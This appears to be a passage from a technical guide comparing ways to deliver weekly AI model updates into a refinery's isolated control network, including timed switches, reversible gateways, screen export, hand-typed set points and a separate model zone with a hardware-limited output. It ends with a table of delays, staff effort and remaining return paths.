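The refinery could instead connect a two-way link for one hour every Monday so the supplier's engineer can log in and install the model. A physical switch keeps the cable disconnected the rest of the time. Waterfall Security sells such a switch as its Secure Bypass module, which lets the site physically control how often and for how long people can connect.

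Limiting the connection to one hour a week, or 0.6% of the time, reduces the risk by less than 99.4%. An attacker who controls the supplier's laptop can wait for Monday, when the link works as well as any other two-way link. A program installed during that hour keeps running after the switch opens. The switch is more effective against attackers who need days to explore the network, or who break in on a Saturday night. The refinery can also shorten the connection. At 100 megabits per second, the file takes 16 seconds to transfer, so most of the hour is for the engineer's work.

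*Unidirectional Security in SCADA* recommends this kind of link for emergencies, provided that staff rarely use it, keep it physically disconnected between uses, and set it to disconnect itself after a fixed time. NCSC similarly wants any use of an emergency account that bypasses normal controls to trigger the most serious alarm. Staff shouldn't use the emergency link for weekly updates, because they would stop taking such a frequent alarm seriously. For routine work, NCSC recommends ordinary access that staff enable only when they need it.

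A reversible gateway also works on a timer but never carries data both ways at once. Waterfall Security's version, FLIP, normally sends readings out and can reverse to let updates in. According to a comment titled *unidirectional gateways* on the technology site Slashdot, the reversal is typically brief so that the copies outside don't fall too far behind. If the refinery turned its gateway inward for ten minutes, the replica would miss ten minutes of furnace readings, and the plant would have to resend them afterwards.

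Waterfall Security's *Safe Enterprise Integration For Chemical Plants* describes a design that avoids the gap by adding a FLIP to an ordinary outbound gateway that runs all the time. An independent control mechanism operates the FLIP on a schedule or for exceptions. But whenever the FLIP points inward, data can flow in both directions at once, as with two opposed diodes. With either design, the inbound file needs the same checks as one that arrives through a permanent inbound diode, and the mechanism that turns the gateway must be out of reach of anyone on the outside network.

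### Letting the supplier watch

Sometimes the supplier needs to see the plant's screens but not control them. In view-only support, software in the plant sends images of a screen out through the diode. The supplier's engineer watches and gives advice by phone while a person at the plant operates the mouse and keyboard. Softprom's *Unidirectional Network Visibility with Disciplined Control*, a reseller's page, lists view-only support and the timed switch as separate products, the first for outside vendors and the second for IT staff.

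A phone call can't carry the Monday file, but the refinery might not need it. If the control network has a powerful enough computer, a plant engineer can retrain the model there each week on the plant's own historian while the supplier watches the results and suggests changes. An intruder who changes readings on the replica can't affect this retraining. The supplier has to be willing to leave its training software at the plant, and that software will also need updates, though probably not every week.

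Nothing enters over the network, but the plant engineer may type whatever a caller suggests. An attacker could impersonate the supplier, and AI can now imitate voices well. The engineer should therefore call the supplier on a known number and refuse any step they don't understand. The exported screen may also show passwords or network addresses, so staff should close other windows first.

This method occupies two skilled people at once, so a two-hour session takes four hours of work, twice as much as the CD.

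### Typing a value in by hand

The simplest way to get a decision into the plant is for an operator to read it on one screen and type it on another. For example, if the copilot recommends 372 °C, the operator considers whether that makes sense before typing it at the console. Only three digits enter the plant, too few to contain a malicious program.

At three seconds per number, retyping the weekly model's 50 million numbers would take nearly five years. A much simpler model might work, since an engineer can type a formula with 12 coefficients in a few minutes and have a colleague check them.

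The refinery could also leave the full model outside the plant, where the supplier can update it freely, and have operators type in only its set points. If the model makes a new recommendation every half hour, as at the power company Vistra, operators would enter 336 a week. At one minute each, that would take 5.6 hours, almost three times as long as carrying in one CD. Operators who type 48 numbers a day will also stop thinking about each one, so the controller should have upper and lower limits to reject out-of-range entries such as 3720.

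A device that reads the copilot's answers and automatically types them into the plant's computer would be a return path, although it would look like a keyboard to that computer. An intruder on the copilot's computer could use the device to type anything.

### Running the model inside the control zone

A model inside the control zone responds fastest of all these arrangements. It reads the furnace's measurements directly and needs no outside connection while it runs. The outbound diode can stay in place. But a mistake by the model, a flaw in the program around it, or anything malicious in the Monday file can reach the controllers without crossing any further boundary.

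NCSC advises against giving monitoring and analytics systems direct control over plant equipment, saying they should "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". A model running inside the plant would follow this advice if it only warned operators about the furnace and had no write access, but an optimiser that sends set points would go against it.

The refinery can still limit what the optimiser can do. It could put the model's computer in its own zone inside the plant and send readings to it through a diode. The set point would come back as an electric current on a single wire, as in Oncken and colleagues' design for remote power commands. The lowest current would mean 360 °C and the highest 380 °C, so even an intruder with full control of the model's computer could send only a temperature in that range. The controller should also limit how fast the set point can change, because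 rapid swings between 360 °C and 380 °C could damage the furnace.

Oncken and colleagues found a precedent in the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor. Its ordinary control system can send commands to safety equipment, but only as on/off signals, each on a connection that serves one function. If the ordinary system sends "close" and the safety system sends "open" to the same valve, a hardware priority circuit passes on "open". The furnace could have a similar circuit that always passes on the operator's set point instead of the model's.

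With this design, the weekly file enters the model's zone and never the controllers' network. Staff still have to bring it in by one of the methods above, and it still needs the hash check and the test on last month's readings. A CD every Monday, a separate zone for the model and a single wire to the controller would be a good combination for the refinery. It keeps nearly all the savings from automatic control, and a bad model can at worst choose a poor temperature within a safe range.

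The table compares the methods for the weekly update. The times are estimates and exclude the test on old readings, which takes equally long with every method.

| Method | Delay | Staff effort per week | Remaining return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned CD | About 2 hours | 2 hours | One checked file a week |
| Inbound diode with file checks | Minutes | 15 minutes to confirm the hash | Any file that passes the checks, at any time unless the plant limits the rate |
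| Reversible gateway | Until the next scheduled reversal | 15 minutes to confirm the hash | Any file that passes the checks during the reversal |
| Timed two-way switch | Until the next connection | 1 hour to supervise the supplier | A full two-way link while the switch is closed |
| Screen export, with retraining at the plant | Until both engineers are free, plus 2 hours | 4 hours for two people | Spoken advice that a person carries out |
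| Retyping set points from a model outside | About a minute for each set point | 5.6 hours | One number at a time, through an operator |
| Model in its own zone inside the plant, with updates on CD | None for set points, about 2 hours for a new model | 2 hours | One checked file a week into the model's zone, and one limited number from there to the controller |
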